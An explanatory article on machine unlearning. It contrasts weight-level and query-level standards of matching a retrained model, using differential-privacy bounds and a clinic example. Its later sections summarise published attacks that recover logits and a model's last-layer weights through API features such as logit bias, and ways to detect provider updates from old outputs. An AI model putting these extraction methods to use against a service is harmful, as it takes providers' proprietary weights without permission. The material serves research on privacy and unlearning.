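# Matching the weights or matching the outputs: two standards for machine unlearning, and which fits closed APIs and open-weight models

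## What an unlearning claim compares, and what outsiders can see

Machine unlearning aims to remove the influence of chosen training data from a trained model. Much of the demand for it came from data protection law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives individuals a right, with exceptions, to have a company delete their personal data, and researchers often take this right to cover the models that the company trained on those data. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) stresses that this interpretation is still under debate.

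Deleting a record from the company's files does not change a model already trained on it. Training has spread the record's influence across the model's weights, and Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) point out in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* that someone who can only query the model can often recover some of it. Training a new model without the record solves the problem, but few operators of large models would pay to do that for every request. An unlearning method instead changes the existing model, and the operator then claims that the result is as good as a freshly trained one. That claim could mean that the two models' weights match, or only that their outputs do.

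### One clinic, one withdrawal

Suppose a clinic trains a small neural network on 12,000 records from 3,000 patients to predict who will need an emergency admission within thirty days. The network's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. This network may have tens of thousands of them, while a large language model has billions. For each new record, the network combines the inputs with the weights to compute a raw score called the logit, say z = 0.85. A fixed formula, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts the logit into a probability, here 0.70. The software may show the doctor the 0.70, or compare it with a cut-off and show only "high risk".

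A language model that drafts the clinic's letters differs mainly in the last step. It computes a logit for every word or word fragment that could come next, converts the logits into probabilities, draws one at random using those probabilities, and repeats the process with the longer text. Someone who reads the letter sees the sampled text, the result of several hundred draws, but none of the probabilities. Someone who holds the parameters can compute the logits and probabilities and generate text, but someone with only a letter or a "high risk" label cannot simply work backwards to the probabilities, logits or parameters.

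Now one patient withdraws her consent. Her four records are the forget set, the training data the clinic has to remove. The other 11,996 are the retain set. The retrained model is what the clinic would get by running the same training procedure from scratch on the retain set alone, so nothing in it can come from her records.

Every unlearning claim, whether about parameters or answers, uses a model retrained without the forget set as its reference. This makes the claim narrower than the word "unlearning" suggests. The retrained model may well predict this patient's admission correctly, because plenty of patients like her remain in the data. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) define the aim as removing only the additional knowledge that exists because the model trained on the forget set. They prefer to call this "untraining"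 and keep "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour, for which the reference would be a model that never saw any example of it.

How much there is to remove depends on the record. Triantafillou and colleagues use a measure from earlier work called the memorisation score, which is the probability that a model gets an example right when the example was in training, minus the probability when it was not. If 95 in 100 models trained with the patient's records classify her correctly, and 94 in 100 trained without them do, her score is 0.01 and there is almost nothing to forget. For a patient with a rare disease, the second figure might be 30 in 100, because her records taught the model something that no other record did.

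An operator can also overshoot by changing the model's output more than retraining would. If retrained models give the patient a risk of around 0.66 and the clinic's "unlearned" model gives her 0.02, or refuses to answer, the gap itself singles her out. Matching a retrained model also doesn't prevent it from producing what the retain set implies. Bogen and colleagues use the example of Spiderman. A developer could remove every copyrighted picture of the character from the training data, and the retrained model might still produce something that resembles him. *Position* (2026), a paper on the overuse of the term "unlearning" in language-model research, therefore treats changes to a model's behaviour as separate from unlearning, however useful they are.

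### Why one retrained model is not enough

Retraining once and comparing the two sets of parameters can't verify unlearning, because retraining twice on identical data already gives two different models. *Instability in clinical risk stratification models using deep learning* (Lopez-Martinez, Yakubovich and colleagues, 2022) lists the causes. Training starts from random parameters and uses the data in small batches in random order, and some techniques switch off parts of the network at random. Even the order in which parallel processors finish can affect the result.

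Retraining a model with a different random seed (the number that fixes its random choices) can change predictions for individual patients a lot while overall accuracy hardly changes. Lopez-Martinez and colleagues trained the same network ten times on the same Stanford health records, changing only the seed, and compared how the ten models ranked patients by risk. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.93 for emergency admissions (1 is perfect agreement) but 0.59 for diabetes admissions. Diabetes had the lowest correlation of the four tasks and only 701 positive cases among about five million training and validation examples, so it shows a bad case for rare outcomes rather than a typical result.

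Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, used simulated patients whose true risks they knew, and trained each model 100 times on the same 500 records. For patients with a true risk between 0.4 and 0.5, the central 95% of the predicted risks spanned about 0.11 for a small network and 0.14 for a larger one, although accuracy over the whole test set varied by only about a tenth of a percentage point. Logistic regression, a much simpler model, gave the same predictions every time when they fitted it with a deterministic method. Differences between models can also appear only when the inputs change. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, took two kidney-injury models that differed only in their random seed and altered the time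 of day and the mix of laboratory tests in their inputs. The two models changed their decisions for largely different patients.

So a mismatch between the clinic's unlearned model and one retrained model is not evidence that unlearning failed, because a second retrained model would not match the first either. The clinic can instead compare the distribution of models that retraining could have produced, over all its random choices, with the distribution that training on everything and then unlearning could have produced. The unlearning claim is that these two distributions are the same or nearly the same.

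Someone who knows some of the random choices made in training can narrow down the models it could have produced. If the clinic publishes its starting parameters and the order of its data, the distributions of unlearned and retrained models must match for that particular start and order, which is harder to achieve. Sarmasarkar and colleagues assume an adversary with exactly this knowledge. If training is deterministic, retraining always produces the same model, so an unlearned model that differs even slightly can be detected. Certified methods for such models therefore add random noise to the parameters and compare the result with a retrained model that received noise in the same way.

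### Indistinguishability, in words and symbols

The usual measure of "nearly so" comes from differential privacy, a framework that limits how much any one record can change what an algorithm puts out. Write U for the random outcome of training and then unlearning, and R for the random outcome of retraining. Take any event S, that is, any set of possible outcomes. U and R are (ε,δ)-indistinguishable if, for every S,

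Pr[U ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[R ∈ S] + δ, and

Pr[R ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U ∈ S] + δ.

The probability of any event under either distribution is at most e^ε times its probability under the other, plus δ. When ε and δ are both zero, the distributions are identical, and researchers call this exact unlearning.

For the clinic, S might be "the model gives the withdrawn patient a risk above 0.9". If this happens in 2% of retrained models, then with ε = 1 and δ = 0 it must happen in between 0.74% and 5.4% of unlearned models, because the limits come from dividing and multiplying 2% by e, about 2.72. The lower limit comes from the second inequality, and it rules out unlearning that makes the event much rarer than retraining would. The definition covers every event, including ones that nobody at the clinic has thought of.

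Even a small δ can allow serious failures. A clinic that retrains without the patient's data 99 times in 100, and otherwise releases the old model unchanged, satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.01. Yet one in a hundred patients who ask for deletion gets nothing. In differential privacy, researchers usually keep δ below one divided by the number of records.

### What a guesser can achieve

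ε is hard to picture, but it translates into a game. A referee tosses a fair coin. On heads the guesser receives an unlearned model, on tails a retrained one, and the task is to tell which. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, used this test to score a competition in which about 1,200 teams tried to make an age-estimating model forget the photographs of users who had asked for deletion.

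Any strategy, however clever, comes down to a set S of outcomes on which the guesser answers "unlearned". Let a be the rate of false alarms (calling a retrained model unlearned) and b the rate of misses (calling an unlearned model retrained). Then Pr[U ∈ S] is 1 − b and Pr[R ∈ S] is a, so the first inequality becomes 1 − b ≤ e^ε·a + δ. Applied to the outcomes outside S, the second becomes 1 − a ≤ e^ε·b + δ. Adding them and rearranging gives

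a + b ≥ 2(1 − δ)/(1 + e^ε).

From even odds the guesser is right with probability 1 − (a + b)/2, which is therefore at most

(e^ε + δ)/(1 + e^ε).

*Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies* (Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues, 2020) proved the corresponding bound for differential privacy by the same addition. It states the bound as an advantage, which is twice the accuracy, minus one, so 0 means no better than a coin toss and 1 means always right. The bound cannot be improved in general, because a guesser reaches it in some cases, as *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (2022) notes. With δ = 0, the bound gives the following figures.

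| ε | e^ε | Best accuracy from even odds | Best advantage | Most unlearned models caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52% | 0.05 | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 62% | 0.24 | 1.6% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73% | 0.46 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 88% | 0.76 | 7.4% |
| 5 | 148 | 99% | 0.99 | 99% |

A guarantee at ε = 0.5 is useful. At ε = 5 it rules out almost nothing, though the unlearning itself may still have gone well, since the guarantee only sets an upper limit on a guesser's success and a real guesser may do much worse. The last column is for a more cautious guesser, who accuses the clinic only when nearly sure. At small ε, that guesser can make very few correct accusations. Pandey, Auddy and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions*, argue for keeping the whole curve, which gives the lowest possible miss rate at each false-alarm rate, because a single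 pair (ε,δ) can describe it badly when a method adds noise to a great many parameters.

People seldom start from even odds. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) gives the general rule for differential privacy with δ = 0, and the same arithmetic applies to unlearning. Seeing the model can multiply the odds by at most e^ε. If an insurer thinks there is a 10% chance that the patient's records were ever in the clinic's data, seeing the model could raise that to about 23% at ε = 1 and 94% at ε = 5.

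The insurer is attempting membership inference, an attack that tries to determine whether a particular record was part of a model's training data. The answer can be harmful by itself. If a model was trained on the records of a clinic that treats only one disease, learning that a person's record was included reveals their diagnosis.

After unlearning, asking whether a model ever trained on a record is nearly the same as asking whether the model was unlearned or retrained, because an unlearned model once trained on the record. The two questions differ when records depend on one another. Humphries and colleagues showed that the differential-privacy bound on membership inference no longer holds in that case, because related records can leak information about the one in question. If the patient's sister stays in the retain set, the retrained model learns from her records too. Even if no one can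 distinguish the unlearned model from the retrained one, whatever her records imply about the patient remains.

### Parameters or answers

S can be a set of parameter values, in which case the guesser has the whole model, or a set of answers, in which case the guesser has only what the model returned to some queries. The inequalities look the same in both cases, and writers on the subject switch between the two meanings. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes the dominant intuition in terms of an observer who has access to a model's outputs, then follows common practice and defines S as a set of parameter values. The competition's organisers defined success over parameters but scored entries on a single output per forgotten photograph, because comparing distributions of millions of parameters directly was computationally impractical.

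Whether the parameters must pass the comparison, or only the outputs, depends first on how outsiders get access to the model. The clinic could run its classifier as a closed API (application programming interface), a service that takes records from other practices and returns a risk or a label. Those practices choose their own queries and can collect many outputs, but the parameter file stays on the clinic's server. Or the clinic could release the model as open-weight by putting the file online. Anyone could then download it, read every parameter, compute logits for the withdrawn patient's record as often as they liked, and continue training the model on their own machines, where the clinic can neither monitor nor recall it. Some services give an intermediate level of access, for example by returning detailed probabilities along with text.

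The same flaw can matter for an open-weight model and not for a closed API. Suppose the unlearned classifier labels every patient "high risk" or "low risk" exactly as a retrained one would, but its logit for the withdrawn patient is far outside the range that retraining produces. A practice that receives only the labels can't detect this however many records it sends, but someone with the weights can detect it with a single calculation.

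## The two standards and how they relate

Baumhauer, Schöttle and Zeppelzauer (2020), in *Machine Unlearning*, wrote one definition for claims about a model and another for claims about its answers. They had in mind a classifier in which one person owns all the training data for a class, such as a face recognition system where each class is one person and deleting the person means deleting the class. They add that the definitions also apply to requests about single records, like the clinic's.

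As before, U is the random outcome of training and then unlearning, and R is the random outcome of retraining on the retain set. Their definition of unlearning requires U and R to have the same distribution over models, which in practice means over parameters. This is the exact form of the weight-level standard. Their definition of weak unlearning requires only that the logits U(X) and R(X) have the same distribution, where X is an input drawn at random from the population the classifier serves. This is a query-level standard, because it covers only the model's outputs.

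Baumhauer and colleagues proposed the weaker definition because it is hard to understand how a neural network represents what it has learned, so the stronger definition may be impossible to meet. They call the stronger definition white-box and the weaker one black-box.

Both definitions compare probabilities to fix a flaw in an earlier definition, which asked only for a model that someone could have obtained without the deleted data. Computers store parameters with finite precision, so anyone could obtain any model by guessing its parameters, with some tiny probability. Under the earlier definition, the clinic could therefore keep its old model unchanged and call it unlearned. Comparing distributions rules this out, because retraining would almost never produce that exact model.

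### Allowing a margin

Exact equality of distributions is rarely attainable for large models. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, therefore allow a margin. Let A be the training algorithm, D the training data and x the record to remove. The removal method M receives the trained model, the data and the record, and returns a new model. M achieves ε-certified removal if, for every set S of models,

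e^(−ε) ≤ Pr[M(A(D), D, x) ∈ S] / Pr[A(D without x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε.

The relaxed version adds δ and requires U and R to be (ε,δ)-indistinguishable over parameters. This must hold for every dataset and every record in it, so a method that works well for a typical patient but badly for one with a rare disease doesn't qualify.

If a model is trained with differential privacy, the removal method can leave it unchanged, since no single record influenced it much. But certified removal does not require differential privacy. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores its training records and answers by looking up the most similar one, is not differentially private, yet deleting a record from its list achieves certified removal with ε = 0. Guo and colleagues study removal separately from differential privacy partly because most differentially private models lose a lot of accuracy.

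Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Machine Unlearning*, keep only one of the two inequalities, the one that stops an event from being much more likely after unlearning than after retraining. Their definition allows an observer to become more confident that the operator did retrain. This weakens the standard substantially. With δ = 0 and ε = 0.5, an outcome that occurs in up to 39% of retrained models could disappear after unlearning, whereas under the two-sided version it would keep at least 61% of its frequency. The clinic still fails the one-sided version if its unlearned model gives the withdrawn patient a risk of 0.02 and retrained models almost never do, because that outcome has become more likely.

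The query-level standard also has approximate versions. *Position* allows the distance to retraining to be measured between behaviours, given a chosen distribution of prompts and a rule for generating text from the model's probabilities. *The Unseen Threat* (Hsu, Niroula and colleagues, 2025) describes certification through "readout functions", which turn a model into a number such as its accuracy or the score of a membership inference attack. Let g be any procedure that sends queries to a model and records the answers. The query-level standard for g requires g(U) and g(R) to be (ε,δ)-indistinguishable, so how much it covers depends on g.

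### Stored state and published model

The word "output" has a second meaning in this literature. Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2020), in *Descent-to-Delete*, distinguish between methods that make the operator's entire internal state indistinguishable from the state after retraining, and methods that do so only for the observable output. In their definitions, the observable output is the published model, which is a full set of parameters, rather than the model's answers. The internal state is everything the operator keeps.

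In their basic method, the operator trains a model, keeps it secret, and adds random noise to every parameter before publishing. When a deletion request arrives, the operator runs a few more steps of gradient descent (the usual training procedure, which adjusts the parameters gradually to reduce the error) on the remaining data. For a suitable error function, this brings the parameters within a known distance of the best ones for those data. The noise added before publishing hides the remaining distance, so the published model meets the weight-level standard. The noiseless copy doesn't, and the operator uses it as the starting point for the next request.

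Neel and colleagues call a method "perfect" if each update can start from the published model, so that the operator doesn't need to keep a secret one. They achieved this for error functions with a single, steeply curved minimum. For flatter ones, their techniques did not seem to give a perfect method with a useful guarantee. They use "strong" and "weak" to describe whether the computation needed to handle a request stays nearly constant as requests accumulate, so their "weak unlearning" is a different concept from that of Baumhauer and colleagues.

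The same notation can cover all these cases if a publishing function f maps what the operator holds to what it releases, and f(U) and f(R) must be indistinguishable. If f returns parameters, this is the weight-level standard for the published model. Gupta and colleagues also allow f to return predictions, in which case the guarantee outsiders need is query-level. The strictest version omits f and compares everything the operator keeps.

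Stored state matters even if no outsider ever sees it, because it can affect later releases. Chourasia and Shah (2022) show in *Forget Unlearning* that an algorithm that stores partial computations to speed up future deletions can satisfy an unlearning guarantee at each release and still reveal a deleted record over a series of releases. They require a deletion method to keep no secret state that deleted records may have influenced.

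They also object to using the retrained model as the reference when people decide to delete their data because of what a model has revealed. In their example, the database is either {−2, −1, 2} or {−2, 1, 2}, and the "model" is simply the sum, which is −1 or 1. If the sum is negative, everyone with a negative number asks for deletion. Otherwise, everyone with a positive number does. The operator retrains perfectly by recomputing the sum without the deleted records, and gets 2 in the first case and −2 in the second. An observer who sees only the new sum, and knows how people react, can tell whether the database used to contain −1 or 1, even though that record has been deleted. The weight-level and query-level standards both have this problem, since both compare with retraining.

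### Matching weights guarantees matching answers

Baumhauer and colleagues state that their strong definition implies their weak one. The general version, for any ε and δ, follows from a short argument about post-processing, meaning any computation on a model that makes no further use of the forget set.

Take a fixed procedure g that turns a model into answers, for instance "send these 50 records and write down the labels". Choose any set T of possible results, and let S be the set of all models for which g gives a result in T. The result falls in T exactly when the model belongs to S, so

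Pr[g(U) ∈ T] = Pr[U ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[R ∈ S] + δ = e^ε · Pr[g(R) ∈ T] + δ.

Exchanging U and R gives the other inequality. If the procedure makes random choices, as a language model does when it samples words, both inequalities hold for each possible outcome of those choices, and therefore also when averaged over the outcomes. This only requires the choices to follow the same rule for both models.

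A weight-level guarantee covers every kind of query with the same ε and δ. At ε = 0.5 and δ = 0, someone guessing whether a model was unlearned or retrained, starting from even odds, is right at most 62% of the time. This holds however many queries they send, even if each query depends on earlier answers. Sending the withdrawn patient's record doesn't help, because the same record would go to an unlearned model and a retrained one. Further training on new data is also post-processing, so the bound still holds.

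The proof fails if the procedure treats the two models differently. Suppose the clinic puts a filter in front of its unlearned model that recognises the patient's records and returns a fixed risk, which a retrained model would not have. Even if the parameters matched perfectly, the answers would still reveal the difference. The same problem arises if the service takes some answers from a cache filled before the deletion. For the guarantee to cover such a service, U has to include the filter or the cache as well as the parameters.

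### Matching answers does not guarantee matching weights

Baumhauer and colleagues point out how a dishonest operator could satisfy their weak definition. The operator keeps the original classifier h, trains a new classifier h′ without the deleted data, and releases the pair (h, h′) as a single model that answers every query with h′. Its logits are exactly those of a retrained model, so it fully meets the query-level standard even though the operator never deleted h. Baumhauer and colleagues conclude that the weak definition applies only to an operator acting in good faith. With the clinic's closed API, h would remain on the server, where users couldn't see it. If the clinic released the pair for download, anyone could extract h and query it directly.

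An honest operator can also match all of a retrained model's outputs without matching its weights. Suppose a model with two parameters computes f(x) = a·b·x. The parameters (1, 2) and (2, 1) both give 2x. If retraining always ended at (1, 2) and unlearning always ended at (2, 1), no query could tell the two apart, but anyone who read the parameters could. Here the difference reveals only that unlearning took place. But (t, 2/t) also gives 2x for any nonzero t, so t could encode anything, including the digits of the withdrawn patient's record.

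Two models that compute the same function, and so answer every query identically, can also react differently to further training. Suppose both are trained to answer 3 when x = 1, using half the squared error and a step size of 0.01. One step changes the weights (1, 2) to (1.02, 2.01) and raises the answer from 2 to 2.05. For the model with weights (4, 0.5), one step changes them to (4.005, 0.54) and raises the answer to 2.16, an increase more than three times as large.

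Real methods have the same gap. To make a classifier forget a whole class, Baumhauer and colleagues multiply the weights of the last layer by a matrix, chosen so that the model misclassifies the deleted class in a natural-looking way. They tested this on small image classifiers that had to forget the class "airplane". For the test, they trained a second program to tell unlearned models from retrained ones by their logits. The program's advantage on airplane pictures was 0.61 when they only removed the airplane output, and 0.15 with their method. This is a large improvement at the query level, but the earlier layers are exactly as they were after training on the airplanes. They acknowledge that this makes the method shallow.

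### Four strengths of a claim about answers

"The answers match" can mean several things. In the table, each version of the query-level standard implies the ones above it.

| What must match | What the guesser receives | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled logits on random inputs | One logit, without the input it belongs to | The answers to particular inputs |
| The answer to each single input | One answer to an input of the guesser's choice | How answers to different inputs go together |
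| The answers to k adaptive queries | k answers, with each query chosen after seeing the earlier answers | Patterns that need more than k answers |
| The whole function | The answer to every possible input | Weights that don't affect any answer |

Weak unlearning, as Baumhauer and colleagues define it, is the version in the first row. It allows large errors. Suppose half of the clinic's patients are over sixty, and retrained models give every older patient a risk of 0.8 and every younger one 0.2. An unlearned model that swaps these two values produces exactly the same pool of risks, and so the same pool of logits. The model could also still remember the withdrawn patient perfectly without visibly changing the pool, because a randomly drawn input will almost never be her record.

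This matters less in their setting, where the forget set is a whole class and makes up a good share of the inputs. In their experiments, they also trained a separate guessing program for each class, which is stricter than the definition requires.

Requiring a match for each single input fixes both problems, because the guesser can now choose the patient's record. But it doesn't cover how the answers to different inputs are correlated. Suppose half of all retrained models label two of her records "high risk" and the other half label both "low risk". To reproduce this split in its unlearned model, the clinic tosses a separate fair coin for each record and stores the results as labels. If the guesser asks about one record, the answer is "high risk" half the time for both kinds of model, so the guesser learns nothing. If the guesser asks about both, the best strategy is to say "unlearned" when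 the labels differ and "retrained" when they agree. This is always right for a retrained model and right half the time for an unlearned one. If both kinds of model are equally likely, the guesser is right 75% of the time, an advantage of 0.5.

The event "the labels differ" has probability ½ under unlearning and 0 under retraining, so δ must be at least ½ whatever ε is. Each answer on its own satisfies ε = 0, but the two together are far from indistinguishable. In differential privacy, k releases that each satisfy ε together satisfy at most kε, but that rule requires each new answer to be indistinguishable given the earlier ones. Here, a retrained model's second label always matches its first, while an unlearned model's second label matches its first only half the time.

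The same trick works for any number of queries. Take k + 1 records, and suppose retrained models always label an even number of them "high risk", with all such patterns equally likely, while the clinic tosses a coin for each record. Any k labels look like independent coin tosses in both cases. With all k + 1, the guesser can check whether the number of "high risk" labels is even, and is again right 75% of the time. Real networks are unlikely to differ this neatly, but the example shows that a guarantee for a thousand queries may not hold for one more.

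Adaptive queries are stronger than queries fixed in advance because one answer can help determine the next query. For example, a model might answer some question with a random number from 1 to 1,000. If the model was unlearned, it mislabels the record with that number, and if it was retrained, it doesn't. Someone who must choose the question and one record in advance has a 1-in-1,000 chance of finding the wrong label, while someone who can read the number before choosing the record finds it every time.

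If the same ε and δ hold for any number of queries, the guarantee covers the whole function, because a computer can represent only finitely many inputs and the guesser could query them all. The function includes only what the service returns, so two classifiers with different logits can still match if the service returns only labels. When the service returns sampled text, a guesser can still estimate the underlying probabilities by sending the same prompt many times.

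### Close weights and indistinguishable weights

*Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, by Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay, disputes the value of the weight-level standard for predicting how a model behaves. It claims that even certified indistinguishability from a retrained model "does not translate into any guarantee on output behaviour", which contradicts the post-processing proof.

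The main evidence is an experiment on five trained image classifiers. It changed only the signs of randomly chosen first-layer weights, which moved each model's full weight vector by at most 2% of its length. On 5,000 test images, accuracy fell by 12 percentage points for the least affected model and by 82 for the most affected, which changed its answer on 99% of the images. A simpler example is the function f(x) = a·b·x. Changing b by a small amount d changes the output by a·d·x, which grows without limit as a grows.

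This shows that two weight vectors can be close together and behave very differently. But the weight-level standard, as the paper itself defines it, compares distributions and doesn't require weight vectors to be close. Suppose an unlearning method always produced models like the worst of the five damaged ones, with about 1% accuracy, while retraining always produced models with about 83%. Anyone could then tell whether a model was unlearned or retrained almost every time by measuring its accuracy on the test images. If 99% of unlearned models and at most 1% of retrained ones have accuracy below 10%, then with δ close to zero, ε must be at least 4.6. A method with a valid guarantee at ε = 1 and the same δ can't behave like this, because if one in 1,000 retrained models falls below some accuracy, at most about 2.7 in 1,000 unlearned ones will.

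Guo and colleagues had already explained why closeness to the retrained model's weights is the wrong test. Their example is a linear model with one weight per feature, trained on records that each have a single non-zero feature. Training starts from zero, so a weight ends up non-zero only if its record was in the data. A removal method might shrink the withdrawn record's weight to 0.0001, which is very close to the retrained model's zero but still reveals that the record was in the data. Conversely, two networks retrained on the same data with different random seeds can have weights that are far apart, even though they come from the same distribution.

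Adding noise can make an unlearned model indistinguishable from a retrained one if their weights are close. Suppose unlearning leaves one weight within 0.01 of its retrained value, and the operator adds noise to both the unlearned and retrained values from a Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with a sharp peak, with scale 0.02. The two noisy weights are then indistinguishable at ε = 0.01/0.02 = 0.5, with δ = 0. With a scale of 0.001, ε would be 10 and the guarantee would be too weak to be useful, although the distance is the same.

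Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay present one piece of evidence about a method with a distributional guarantee. For one forgotten image, they mapped the regions that most influenced the decisions of an unlearned model and a retrained model, and the two maps looked clearly different. But they compared only one model of each kind. Without maps from several retrained models, we can't tell whether two retrained models would have differed just as much.

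Other papers mix up the same ideas. *Towards Source-Free Machine Unlearning* (2025) defines "parameter indistinguishability" as the unlearned and retrained results being "very close to each other", which leaves out probabilities. Hsu and colleagues correctly state the post-processing rule, but claim that with ε = δ = 0 an unlearned and a retrained model must agree on every training sample. Equal distributions don't imply this, since even two retrained networks disagree about some patients.

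The criticism is partly right. The sign-flip experiment is a fair warning about the many unlearning methods that only try to bring the weights close to those of a retrained model and add no calibrated noise. Even a proven guarantee can be too loose to constrain the model's behaviour, as it is at ε = 5.

The noise can also reduce accuracy. Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay added random noise to all the weights of the same five classifiers and reported the smallest amount they tried that lowered accuracy by at least ten points. For one standard network, noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 cut accuracy from 81% to 32%. If an operator needs that much noise to hide the remaining distance, the guarantee is still valid, but it is relative to a retrained model that received the same noise and is just as inaccurate.

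The remaining objection is that retraining itself may not give people what they want. In another test from the same paper, a classifier retrained without certain images recognised only 33% of them, while the original recognised 84%. But when each model produced a list of likely labels, designed to include the right one 95% of the time, the retrained model's lists included the right label for the forgotten images almost as often as the original's. An unlearned model that matched the retrained one perfectly would do the same. The paper therefore proposes limiting unwanted answers directly, without comparing the model to a retrained one.

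## Working out what an outsider can reach

Before choosing between the two standards, an operator needs to list who might play the guesser and what each of them can see. The clinic's list could include the practices that use its classifier, an insurer with an account, the patient who withdrew, a former employee, and a thief who copies the server's files. For each person, the clinic writes down what the service returns, how many queries they can send, whether they can train the model further, and what they kept from before the deletion. Each entry describes a procedure g, and the claim holds against that person if g(U) and g(R) are indistinguishable. The former employee and the thief may reach the stored state, so covering them requires comparing everything the clinic keeps.

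People can pool their queries and saved answers. If anyone can open an account, the clinic should count queries across all accounts. If a practice might sell its log of old answers to the insurer, the clinic should assume the insurer has it.

The clinic should also assume that the guesser has the patient's record and knows how both kinds of model behave, because the bound has to hold against such a guesser. A real outsider usually lacks the retain set and so can't retrain the clinic's model, but they can train substitutes on similar data. In *WARP*, Maheri, Cadet and colleagues (2025) trained 64 substitute image classifiers and unlearned ten random forget sets from each to find out how a forgotten example differs from one the model never saw.

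### Labels and text

A practice that receives only "high risk" or "low risk" can compare those labels with the ones retrained models would give. With a cut-off of 0.5, it can't distinguish a risk of 0.93 from a risk of 0.66, and asking again about the same record gives it no new information. But it can change the record a little at a time, such as by altering the patient's age, and note where the label flips. This shows roughly how far she is from the cut-off, which the label alone doesn't show.

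Repeating a query does help with the model that drafts letters, because it samples new text each time. Suppose retrained models mention the patient's diagnosis in 1% of drafts and the unlearned model does so in 2%. In 10,000 drafts that is about 100 mentions against about 200, and chance would typically move each count by only 10 to 15. A guesser who can pay for enough queries can therefore overcome the sampling noise, but still has to know how much retrained models differ from one another.

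Many services have let customers add a fixed amount, called a logit bias, to the logits of chosen tokens (the words or word fragments that the model picks from), for example to block a word. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that a customer with this setting could recover the logits even if the service returned only text. Their best text-only method needed 3.7 queries per logit and was accurate to about 18 bits, or roughly five significant digits.

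### Probabilities and logits

If the clinic's service returns the risk itself, the practice sees 0.93, while retrained models give about 0.66. The practice can then see any difference larger than the normal spread between retrained models, even if it never changes a label.

Language-model services that return scores usually give log-probabilities for the few most likely tokens. These can contain information the customer didn't ask for. *What do your logits know?* (2026) used probes, small classifiers that try to predict a given fact from a model's numbers, and reports that they predicted attributes unrelated to the customer's question better than chance from the 20 highest logits, with as few as 100 data points. For an unlearning claim, matching the top answer to each question is therefore not enough when the service also returns scores for other likely tokens.

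With enough scores, an outsider can even recover some of the weights. The last layer of a language model multiplies a list of internal numbers, typically a few thousand, by a table of weights to produce a score (logit) for each token, of which there may be 100,000. Every list of logits the model can produce therefore lies in a low-dimensional linear subspace determined by the last layer. Anyone who collects enough outputs can map this subspace and work out how many internal numbers there are and what the last layer's weights are, up to a change of coordinates.

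Carlini and colleagues recovered the complete last layers of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. They also recovered the hidden dimension (the length of the model's internal vectors) of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo. OpenAI confirmed that the results were correct and asked them not to publish the gpt-3.5-turbo figures. The researchers estimated that recovering the full last layer of those models would cost $2,000 to $8,000, but did not attempt it, to protect the weights.

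The last layer is a small part of a model. In Llama 7B, an open model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a hidden dimension of 4,096, it has about 131 million of the 7 billion weights, or 2%. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to a second layer.

An attacker who recovers a layer this way computes it from the model's answers, so a query-level guarantee that covers those answers also covers the layer. Layer recovery therefore doesn't by itself make the weight-level standard necessary for a closed model. But the guarantee has to cover enough answers. Extracting babbage's last layer took up to 40 million queries, so a guarantee for only the first thousand would not apply.

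Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently found the same weakness, which they reported in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They estimated that gpt-3.5-turbo's embedding size, the length of its internal vector for each token, was at most about 4,600 to 4,650. They guessed that the true size was 4,096, because designers usually choose powers of two and faulty outputs would inflate the estimate.

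Their more useful result for unlearning is that the region works as a signature. An output from one saved version of Pythia-70m, a small open model, fitted that version's region but not those of the versions saved just before and after it. Someone who kept old outputs can therefore work out what kind of update a provider has made. If the logits change but the region stays the same, the provider has changed a hidden prompt or trained only part of the model. If the whole region changes, the provider has probably trained the whole model.

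Retraining from a random start produces a new last layer, so the model's outputs fall in a new region. An unlearning method that leaves the last layer unchanged keeps the old region, so anyone with old outputs could tell that the provider had not retrained, even if every answer looked plausible.

After Carlini and colleagues reported the attack privately, OpenAI and Google changed their services to block it or make it more expensive. Finlayson and colleagues argue that, in theory, hiding log-probabilities isn't enough. Once one person has mapped the region and shared it, each further full output takes about 24 times fewer queries for a model of the size they assumed. Removing the logit bias setting would work, since nobody knew how to recover full outputs without it, but customers find it useful.

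Access to log-probabilities can also depend on the settings of a single request. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message according to which "reasoning models", which work through intermediate steps before answering, don't support them. But in *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a thread from January 2026, a customer reports getting log-probabilities from both models by turning reasoning off. These are customers' reports, not official documentation, and OpenAI could change the behaviour at any time. An operator whose claim depends on outsiders seeing only text has to check every combination of settings, and again after each change to the service.

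### Fine-tuning on the provider's machines

Some closed services also let customers train the model. OpenAI's developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning* describes the process. The customer uploads a file with at least ten example prompts and the desired answers. OpenAI adjusts the model's weights on its own machines and gives the customer a name for querying the new model. The customer can also query copies saved after each of the last three passes through the file, but never receives the weights.

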